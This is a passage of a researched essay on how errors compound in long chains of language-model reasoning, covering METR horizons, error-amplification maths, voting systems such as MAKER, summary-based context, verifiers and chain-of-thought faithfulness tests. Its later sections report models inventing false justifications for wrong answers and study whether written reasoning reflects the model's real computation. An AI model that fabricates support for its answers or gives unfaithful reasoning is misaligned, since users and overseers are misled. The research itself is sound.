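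The horizon doesn't show how many steps a model can chain without error, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures a task's difficulty by human working time, and that AI agents usually take fewer actions than people do. The agents also have tools, so they can check their work by running code and reading the error messages before they go on, which a plain chain of thought can't do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Greater reliability lowers $e$, while adapting to mistakes breaks the assumption that errors are permanent.

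A constant error rate fits the pattern of failures poorly. An agent using GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run independently had an even chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Success evidently depends much more on the task than on luck at each step, perhaps because some tasks contain a step that the agent can't do.

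Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how task difficulty depends on length, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If the error rate per minute of human work were constant, a model that succeeds on 97% of 3-minute tasks should succeed on about 74% of 30-minute tasks and 5% of 5-hour ones. Fithian found instead that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. A tenfold increase in length can therefore lower the success rate a little or a lot, depending on the starting length.

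The absolute values of METR's horizons are also rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new tasks, 27 hours could be 12 or 62, and even 12 hours would be far from a collapse.

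### How an error travels from one step to another

In LeCun's formula, all errors are equally fatal. Li and colleagues ask how much damage an error does by the end of the chain. Their answer also explains why extra steps hurt some kinds of reasoning and improve others.

The Jacobian $J_i^{(t)}$ is the matrix that describes how the model's output at step $t$ of a chain responds to a very small change in an earlier step $i$. Its spectral norm, $\|J_i^{(t)}\|$, is the largest factor by which step $t$ can scale that change. For the ten-number sum, the norms are the multipliers 1 and 3.

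Let $e^{(t)}$ be the error that the model would make at step $t$ if all the earlier text were correct. Its actual error, working from its own text, is approximately

$$\hat{e}^{(t)} \approx e^{(t)} + \sum_{i<t} J_i^{(t)} \hat{e}^{(i)}$$

The sum is what step $t$ inherits from the steps before it. Those steps inherited part of their errors too, so a single mistake reaches the end of the chain by many routes. Li and colleagues add up the routes with a recursive formula:

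$$\rho_i^{(t)} = \|J_i^{(t)}\| + \sum_{k=i+1}^{t-1} \|J_k^{(t)}\| \, \rho_i^{(k)}$$

The term outside the sum is the direct route from step $i$ to step $t$, and the sum covers every route that passes through some step $k$ on the way. (In the paper, each norm is the largest value it takes over all inputs.)

For example, an error at step 1 can reach step 4 directly, through step 2, through step 3, or through both. If every norm is 0.5, these routes contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to a factor of 1.125. The error can therefore grow even though each dependence halves it. In a longer chain where every step reads every earlier one, the factor reaches about 19 after ten steps. If each step reads only the one before it, there is only one route, and the factor after ten steps is about 0.001.

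On this view, a running total helps somewhat if the model uses it in later steps instead of the working that led to it, because this removes most of the ways an error in that working could affect those steps. It helps much less if the model keeps drawing on all the earlier text.

Li and colleagues then bound the extra loss that a model suffers at the last step $T$ from working on its own text. Apart from a correction for curvature, the bound is

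$$C_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \rho_t^{(T)} \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest error the model makes at step $t$ when the earlier text is correct, and $C_1$ depends on how the final answer is scored. Training reduces the errors $\varepsilon_t$ but does nothing directly about the factors $\rho_t^{(T)}$.

The factors can also shrink. Li and colleagues prove this for small attention models that learn to find the unknown weights of a function from examples. The correct steps are those of gradient descent, a procedure that starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it to fit the examples better. For linear functions, the trained model has

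$$J_{i-1}^{(i)} \approx I - \frac{\eta}{n} XX^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $X$ holds the $n$ examples and $\eta$ sets the size of each change. This matrix has a norm below 1. Each step moves the guess closer to the answer from wherever it stands, so it also removes part of any earlier error, and a longer chain ends nearer the truth.

The proof for quadratic functions applies only when the starting guess is already a scaled-down copy of the correct weights, at least three quarters of their size, and the network starts training from a suitable setting. More generally, later steps in successive approximation can correct earlier errors because every step is directed at the same target. This kind of correction is usually missing from a chain of deductions, where each step is only meant to follow from the last one.

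### Seven tasks with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning Qwen-1.5B, a small open model. Five of their tasks are standard algorithms on a ten-node network. Dijkstra's and Bellman-Ford find shortest paths, Prim's finds the set of links that joins every node with the lowest total weight, and breadth-first and depth-first search visit the nodes in a set order. In the other two tasks, "cyclic" and "symmetry", the model tracks the values of variables through a chain of relations. The last two columns give results on inputs 10% longer than those in training.

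| Task | No steps | All steps | Li and colleagues' method | No steps, longer inputs | All steps, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 53.3% | 73.1% | 76.2% | 29.8% | 42.1% |
| Bellman-Ford | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.3% | 42.9% | 47.2% |
| Prim | 56.2% | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.0% | 34.1% |
| Breadth-first search | 85.9% | 86.0% | 88.3% | 48.5% | 56.2% |
| Depth-first search | 71.4% | 54.6% | 74.4% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
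| Cyclic | 66.8% | 89.2% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 80.0% |
| Symmetry | 48.5% | 55.8% | 62.2% | 31.2% | 48.8% |

Written steps helped on five tasks, made no real difference on breadth-first search and seriously hurt performance on depth-first search. This may be because depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backtracking, so an early mistake changes the order of everything after it. Two methods that train a model to do without most of its written steps scored above 72% on depth-first search, which also suggests that the written trace was the problem.

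Averaged over the seven tasks, the advantage of writing out steps grew from about 6 points on shorter inputs to about 9 on longer ones. If extra steps mainly added chances to fail, we would expect it to shrink. Both approaches lost a lot of accuracy on the longer inputs, but the models that answered directly lost more. On Prim's algorithm, however, the advantage became a small deficit.

Li and colleagues' method has two parts. The first trains the model on a random selection of the steps in each solution. On Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, this reduced the sum of the amplification factors 92-fold and 181-fold, respectively, compared with training on every step. Using fewer steps also made each remaining step harder and therefore less accurate, so the lowest loss came at an intermediate number of steps. The second part rounds the network's weights to as little as one bit each during training,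 which makes its outputs less sensitive to changes in the input. One-bit weights reduced the sum a further 3.6-fold and 5.8-fold.

Those reductions are much larger than the gains in accuracy. On Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, the full method scored only three or four points higher than training on every step. The factor seems to indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

The bound is very loose. For Qwen-1.5B it was about 8 times the loss it was meant to limit, and for two other small models, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, it was between 100,000 and a million times too large. Within each of those models, it still ranked the training methods in the right order. The direct measurements of growing loss covered chains of at most six steps, so they provide little evidence about chains of hundreds.

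The mathematics also leaves out the rounding on which the hopeful view depends. A Jacobian needs outputs that change smoothly, but written text changes in jumps, so Li and colleagues treat each output as a weighted average of token codes, like the soft tokens described earlier. A small disturbance shifts this average slightly even when it wouldn't change the written text. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small disturbance may switch the written text from one to the other, but the average still shifts only slightly. The factor can therefore overstate the spread of small disturbances and understate the damage from a flipped token.

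### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Besides multiplying, an early error can spread when a model makes further false claims to fit it, often ones the model can recognise as false. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues described this in ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "snowballing" hallucinations. When asked whether a number was prime, for example, the models tended to answer at once and then support a wrong answer with an invented factorisation. When the researchers showed them such claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

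Those models stated a conclusion before doing any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in work done in the right order. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to the running total and wrote the new total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any mistake would be one of execution. In this first experiment, the model wrote only the total, with no reasoning.

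Of the seven models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the end of the fifteenth turn without a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn, so the later turns must have been less reliable than the first. Each total was a checkpoint that was only written down, and writing it did not keep the error rate from rising.

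Accuracy could fall in later turns because the text is longer or because it contains errors. The edited histories described earlier separate these two causes. When the history contained no errors, open models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so increasing model size had largely solved the problem of length. Errors in the history still lowered the accuracy of these models, and increasing their size did not reduce this effect.

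Sinha and colleagues trace the effect to a model's tendency to continue patterns, which also lets it pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so there is no reason to expect size alone to remove the effect.

Ordinary models still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose, even when they were asked to reason in writing before each total. Sinha and colleagues suspected that this might happen only because the edited totals clashed with the reasoning next to them, so they also used a program to generate reasoning that matched the totals, and the effect remained.

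Only the Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think first were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The models' context also excludes their reasoning from previous turns, which may help them handle each turn independently.

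The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. This would explain why errors in those answers did not carry over, but it also means that the earlier totals were hardly serving as checkpoints, since a model can't save work with a written result it never uses.

Self-conditioning is harder to establish outside such a controlled task. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resembled self-conditioning. An agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier error or facing the same difficulty again. The records can't show which, because the agents' histories weren't edited.

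### Longer sums in a single turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than about six. Models that reasoned first could add far more.

| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
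| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent and equally likely at every addition, GPT-5's result would imply about one unrepaired error in 10,000 additions. These models differ from DeepSeek-V3 in many ways besides their reasoning, so comparing models within one family is more informative. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions, while R1, the version of it that DeepSeek trained to reason, managed more than 100.

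Because addition has a parallel shortcut, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, which researchers generally believe have no such shortcut. None of the models could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it. These figures date from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do considerably, given how much METR's time horizons have lengthened since GPT-5.

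Another of their experiments tested how often a model should write a checkpoint. They fixed the total number of additions and varied how many the model did between written totals. If each written total were mainly a risk, models should have done better with fewer of them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did do worse when it had to report after every few additions, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did best with very frequent or very rare totals and badly in between. No spacing was best for both, so how much harm an extra checkpoint does appears to depend on the model as much as on the task.

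Sinha and colleagues tried several ways to stop errors from leading to more errors. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly. They also told models to check the previous total before continuing, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checking filled the available context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

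Deleting old turns worked better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better the fewer turns were kept. Deletion suits a running sum unusually well because the next turn requires only the latest total from earlier turns.

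## The view that a checkpoint helps only if it is checked or isolated

Deleting old turns limits the damage from a wrong checkpoint, because the model can no longer read the mistake. Testing each result before later steps use it is another protection. The third view holds that a checkpoint needs at least one of these protections to be useful.

Computers protect stored data in much the same way. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory, and nothing about the flipped bit shows that it changed. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it reads a wrong value only when at least two copies flip. If each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping, this happens about three times in a million. But the copies have to fail independently, since a fault that flips all three leaves them matching but wrong. The machine must also compare the copies before it uses the value.

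Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, puts every checkpoint to a vote and isolates it from the earlier text. It completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

### One move per call

The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves.

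Each call to the model in MAKER covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that uses another disk. The model reasons briefly, then writes its move and the resulting position.

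Before counting votes, the program discards any reply that runs past 750 tokens or is in the wrong format, such as one whose position doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues could have repaired many of the badly formatted replies, but they suspected that the reasoning behind them was often flawed too. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

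MAKER samples answers for each move until one has $k$ more votes than any other. It then passes the winning move and position to the next call and discards the reasoning, so each position is a checkpoint that is both checked and isolated.

### How the required lead affects reliability

Suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes that disagree are easier to outvote. With each vote, the correct answer's lead rises by one with probability $p$ and falls by one with probability $1-p$. Voting stops when the lead reaches $k$ or $-k$.

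Take any series of votes that the correct answer wins. It contains $k$ more correct votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives a series that the wrong answer wins, and the original series is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the chance that the correct answer wins is

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

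Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. With $p = 0.99$, the results are as follows.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that every move is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about one vote per move, because all the votes usually go to the correct answer. Each additional vote in the required lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a task can have about 99 times as many steps at the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

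Voting works best on small steps. If each call made $m$ moves, two replies would match only if they agreed on the whole sequence. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the compute per move needed for a usable vote grows as $1/p^{m-1}$. With $p = 0.99$, compared with one move per call, it is about 2.7 times higher for 100 moves and about 23,000 times higher for 1,000. Under the independent-error model, cutting a task into smaller steps helped only if each step was reliable enough, but with voting it also makes checking practical.

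### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They used these error rates to estimate the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle. The table shows some of the estimates from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

| Model | Wrong moves | Required lead $k$ | Projected cost |
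|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none works | – |

They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning before it answers, and set $k$ to 3. They chose it over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because the service that hosted gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. The formula gives this set-up about a 99% chance of success, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

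Isolation alone would not have been enough. With a single vote per move and an error rate of 0.22%, the model would have made about 2,300 wrong moves over the full puzzle. It would have had an even chance of making about 315 moves without an error, which is enough for eight disks but not nine.

Isolation still helped. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, whereas accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' running sums fell as the history grew. Isolation may also have made voting more useful. Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting, perhaps because all their samples were generated from the same history, so an old mistake could cause errors in several of them at once.

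The votes were not fully independent, however. In a preliminary test on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

One move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. Some replies mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the move, but some wrote 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. MAKER compares the move and the position together, so it counted these as different answers, which helped the correct answer win.

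### The dispute over Towers of Hanoi

Meyerson and colleagues chose Towers of Hanoi because it was a recent benchmark for language models and could be made as long as needed by adding disks. The benchmark had started a dispute about whether language models can reason, which they left aside. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The models solved small Towers of Hanoi puzzles but failed completely on larger ones, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Meyerson and colleagues report that performance starts to decline after five or six disks. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from Cognizant, where most of them work, puts the complete failure beyond about eight.

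Alex Lawsen replied that many of the failures came from limits on answer length, and that models could write a program that solves the puzzle. The length limits explain failures on the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution takes more than 300,000 tokens, more than the tested models could write. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,500 tokens, and Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still found failures at around eight disks when they had models solve the puzzle in shorter stretches. Sheraz Khan and colleagues argued that the original test measured what models can do without tools, since models with tools could solve much larger puzzles.

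Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can fall sharply without a sudden change in the model's reasoning. A model that gets each move right with 99.9% probability would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. MAKER's result supports this explanation for the execution of a known procedure, but it doesn't show whether a model could have found the procedure itself.

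### Carrying forward a short written state

In Towers of Hanoi, the position of the disks and the previous move are enough to choose the next move. In most reasoning, nobody knows in advance what later steps will need. *The Markovian Thinker* handles this crudely, by keeping the most recent text. In its main experiment, the last 4,000 tokens of each 8,000-token chunk carry over to the next. With this overlap, five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The first 100 tokens of reasoning are also kept, in case they contain a plan.

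*The Markovian Thinker* compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in this way with the same model trained to write one continuous chain of up to 24,000 tokens. The chunked model did as well or better on mathematics contests, science questions and coding problems. When the models were allowed to write more than in training, the continuous model stopped improving, while the chunked model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens.

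This shows that a model can do without most of its old reasoning, but not that the old reasoning was harmful. The researchers aimed to save computation, and they suggest that the chunked model may have done better because language models learn mostly from short texts. The carried text is also unedited, so a mistake in the last 4,000 tokens passes into the next chunk.

In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a summary instead. Each new round starts with only the question and the latest summary. The model decides when to end a round, and reinforcement learning rewards every summary in a successful attempt. *InftyThink+* compares this method with training on one continuous chain, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions.

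| Model and training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, one continuous chain | 47.3% | 14,450 |
| 1.5B, summaries | 54.0% | 20,020 |
| 1.5B, summaries, rewarded for using fewer rounds | 50.6% | 10,660 |
| 4B, one continuous chain | 57.1% | 13,630 |
| 4B, summaries | 58.7% | 15,690 |
| 4B, summaries, rewarded for using fewer rounds | 56.7% | 10,320 |

The smaller model gained almost seven points from summaries, though it also wrote more. When rewarded for using fewer rounds, it still beat the continuous chain and wrote about a quarter less. The larger model gained less than two points, and this advantage disappeared when it had to be brief. Summaries seem to help a weaker model much more than a stronger one, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

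The quality of the summaries also affected the results. Yan and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's summaries with ones from another language model. Before reinforcement learning, the replacement raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, it lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%, evidently because the model had learned to write summaries that suited its own later reasoning. Forcing the model to summarise after a fixed or random number of tokens lowered the score by a similar amount.

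This method does not test whether a summary is true. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) combines isolation with a form of checking. After each round, the system discards the reasoning and keeps a structured record of the current state, a list of past actions and a critic's comments. The next decision depends mainly on that record and the criticism, and much less on old reasoning that may contain mistakes.

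### What a carried state leaves out

Isolation creates a new kind of error, since a correct summary can omit something that a later step needs. *The Markovian Thinker* uses crosswords to expose this problem, because the model has to remember every word it has filled in. Two larger models without special training did about as well in chunks as in a continuous chain on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids. Carrying over too little also hurt the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. It did about as well with 4,000-token chunks as with 8,000-token ones, but clearly worse with 2,000-token chunks, which carry over only 1,000 tokens.

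AI agents that work for hours face the same problem. When an agent's context is nearly full, the surrounding software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries leave out. In one test, the agent had to rebuild a program and was not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message.

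On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The loss grew because each summary drew on the last one, and nothing in the context could restore a lost rule. Rules were lost even though the summary request explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

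The scores on these tasks barely reflected the loss. Forcing compaction earlier, and therefore more often, did not measurably change the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the earliest setting. Salle and colleagues attribute the other two models' stable performance to the files that agents leave on disk. An agent can reread its own code to see how far it has got, but the code doesn't contain the rule against using the internet.

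They found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A carried state can therefore be good enough to finish a task but still omit conditions the user set.

### Checks by documents, logic solvers and proof checkers

A vote only measures whether a model agrees with itself, so it misses errors that all the samples share, which a check against an outside source can catch. *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks facts while a model is still reasoning. After each paragraph, a second model picks out the factual claims that bear on the question, and the system searches a collection of documents for evidence on each one. The second model then corrects only the wrong words. The first model continues from the corrected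 paragraph and never reads the original error.

In their example, a model has to give the birth date of a film's director. It names the wrong director, Jim Abrahams, and then gives the wrong birth date. A check at the end corrects the name but doesn't repair the reasoning the model has already built on the wrong one.

Xu and colleagues tested the system with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on five sets of factual questions. The scores combine exact matches with partial credit for overlapping words.

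| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning without documents | 21.8 |
| One search before reasoning | 31.6 |
| Searches during reasoning (Search-o1) | 41.5 |
| Checks during reasoning (CheckRLM) | 45.4 |

Most of the improvement over reasoning without documents came from having documents at all. The four-point lead over Search-o1 is a better measure of the value of checking, but it may come partly from the second model, which was more than twice the size of the first. The best evidence is a comparison in which Xu and colleagues moved the check to the end of the reasoning. Checking along the way scored higher on every dataset, which supports checking a result before later steps use it.

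In 2025, Yu Feng and colleagues built VeriCoT, which uses a logic solver to check each step in a chain of thought. A language model translates the step into formal logic, and the solver tests whether it follows from the question, earlier steps or common knowledge. Suppose a contract requires tenants to give 30 days' notice, and the model concludes that Anna must do so. The solver will reject this step unless a premise states that Anna is a tenant. The solver's reasoning is reliable, but the translation and the common-knowledge premises come from a language model, and either can be wrong.

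Proof checkers such as Lean avoid some of this risk because the model writes its reasoning in a formal language from the start. Lean lists the goals that remain to be proved, the model proposes a step, and Lean either rejects the step or updates the list. The updated list is the strongest kind of checkpoint, because Lean has checked the step that led to it and the rest of the proof doesn't depend on how the model got there.

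In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean. If they had mistranslated one, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### Supplied methods, shared errors and wrong plans

MAKER's task was unusually favourable. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps and put the method in the prompt, and a short program could have produced every move at almost no cost. They did this deliberately, to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, and Cognizant describes the result as the execution of a known plan. The supplied method can't fully explain the success, since the models Shojaee and colleagues tested failed even when given the algorithm. But the result doesn't show how a system would find good steps for a less familiar problem.

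Meyerson and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 mini propose ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and vote on the proposals, repeating the process up to five levels deep. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But there are well-known ways to split a multiplication problem, while dividing a research problem into useful parts may be as hard as solving it.

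Voting also lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and the wrong votes all agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2%. With a required lead of three, a single step like this among a million caps the chance of solving the whole task at 23%, however low the average error rate is. The correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but a shared misreading tends to make them agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or mixing different models to make errors less alike. In their puzzle, a simple program could also have rejected the attempts to move disk 13, since that move was illegal.

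Checking individual steps cannot correct a bad plan. The Tower of Hanoi procedure in MAKER's prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the model could follow the procedure perfectly and every step could pass the vote, but the whole stack would end up on the wrong peg.

The same can happen in Lean. To prove that at least one of two statements is true, a model may choose either one and try to prove it. Lean will accept the choice even if that statement is false, and the model can then take many valid steps towards a proof that doesn't exist.

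## The view that the written steps may not carry the reasoning

Checks, votes and summaries protect an answer only if the model uses the written text, and sceptics doubt that it always does. A model might reach its answer through its internal states and write a plausible derivation alongside. Better scores with written reasoning don't prove that the model uses what it wrote, because a model that answers well after writing 200 words might have done just as well after writing 200 different ones.

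### Two carries in one multiplication

Suppose a model multiplies 46 by 13 using long multiplication. For 46 × 3, it writes 6 × 3 = 18, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 1. Then it writes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13, which makes the first row 138. For 46 × 10, it writes 6 × 1 = 6 with a carry of 0, then 4 × 1 + 0 = 4, and puts a zero on the end to get 460. The two rows add up to 598.

Suppose a researcher stops the model after the first carry, changes the 1 to a 3 and lets the model continue. If the model uses the changed carry, it gets 4 × 3 + 3 = 15, a first row of 158 and a total of 618. An error in this carry then changes the answer, so it is worth catching.

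The researcher then restores the first carry and changes the one in the second row from 0 to 3. If the model follows the written procedure, the second row should become 760 and the total 898. But multiplying by ten needs no carrying, so a model that copies 46 and adds a zero will write 460 whatever the carry is, and still get 598. In that case the second carry doesn't affect the answer, and a checker that corrected it would change nothing. The two carries look equally important on the page, and the researcher can see the difference only by editing them.

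### What the tests can show

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states that if a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer predictably. In the example, the answer should change from 598 to 618, not just to a different answer. Researchers use four main versions of this general test.

| Test | What an unchanged answer suggests | What a changed answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
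| Cut the text short | The missing part wasn't needed | The answer was still open at the cut |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignored the step or repaired the mistake | Later steps used the mistake |
| Replace the text with filler | The content wasn't needed | The content mattered, or the filler disrupted the model |
| Swap in another problem's reasoning | The model didn't use details of this problem from the text | It did use them, or the mismatch disrupted it |

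Tests that replace a model's latent thoughts can give different results depending on the replacement. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason latently before choosing a chess move, and about 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing its latent thoughts with one fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, made no difference, and deleting them reduced performance slightly. Setting them to zero cut legal moves to 9%. A researcher who tried only zeros might conclude that the model was using the content of its thoughts, but the zeros probably just disrupted it.

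### The 2023 experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues applied the first three tests to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging only four sentences each. In one experiment, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

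In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning became 20%, it calculated 6%. Since 6% wasn't one of the options, it chose 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. They scored each set by the area above the curve, so a score of 0 means the answer never changed.

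| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
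| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. How much the answers depended on the written steps didn't closely match how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence although its accuracy rose by only one point, so written steps can pass on errors even where writing them hardly helps.

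Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, which suggests the model wasn't just using the extra tokens for hidden computation. Rewording the reasoning barely affected accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often as the models got larger and the sums got easier.

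### When the answer becomes fixed

Models now often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so more of that text may come after the answer is fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open reasoning models. They tried three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model read the partial text and report any answer the text indicated.

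On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the reader could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began with much lower accuracy and improved together.

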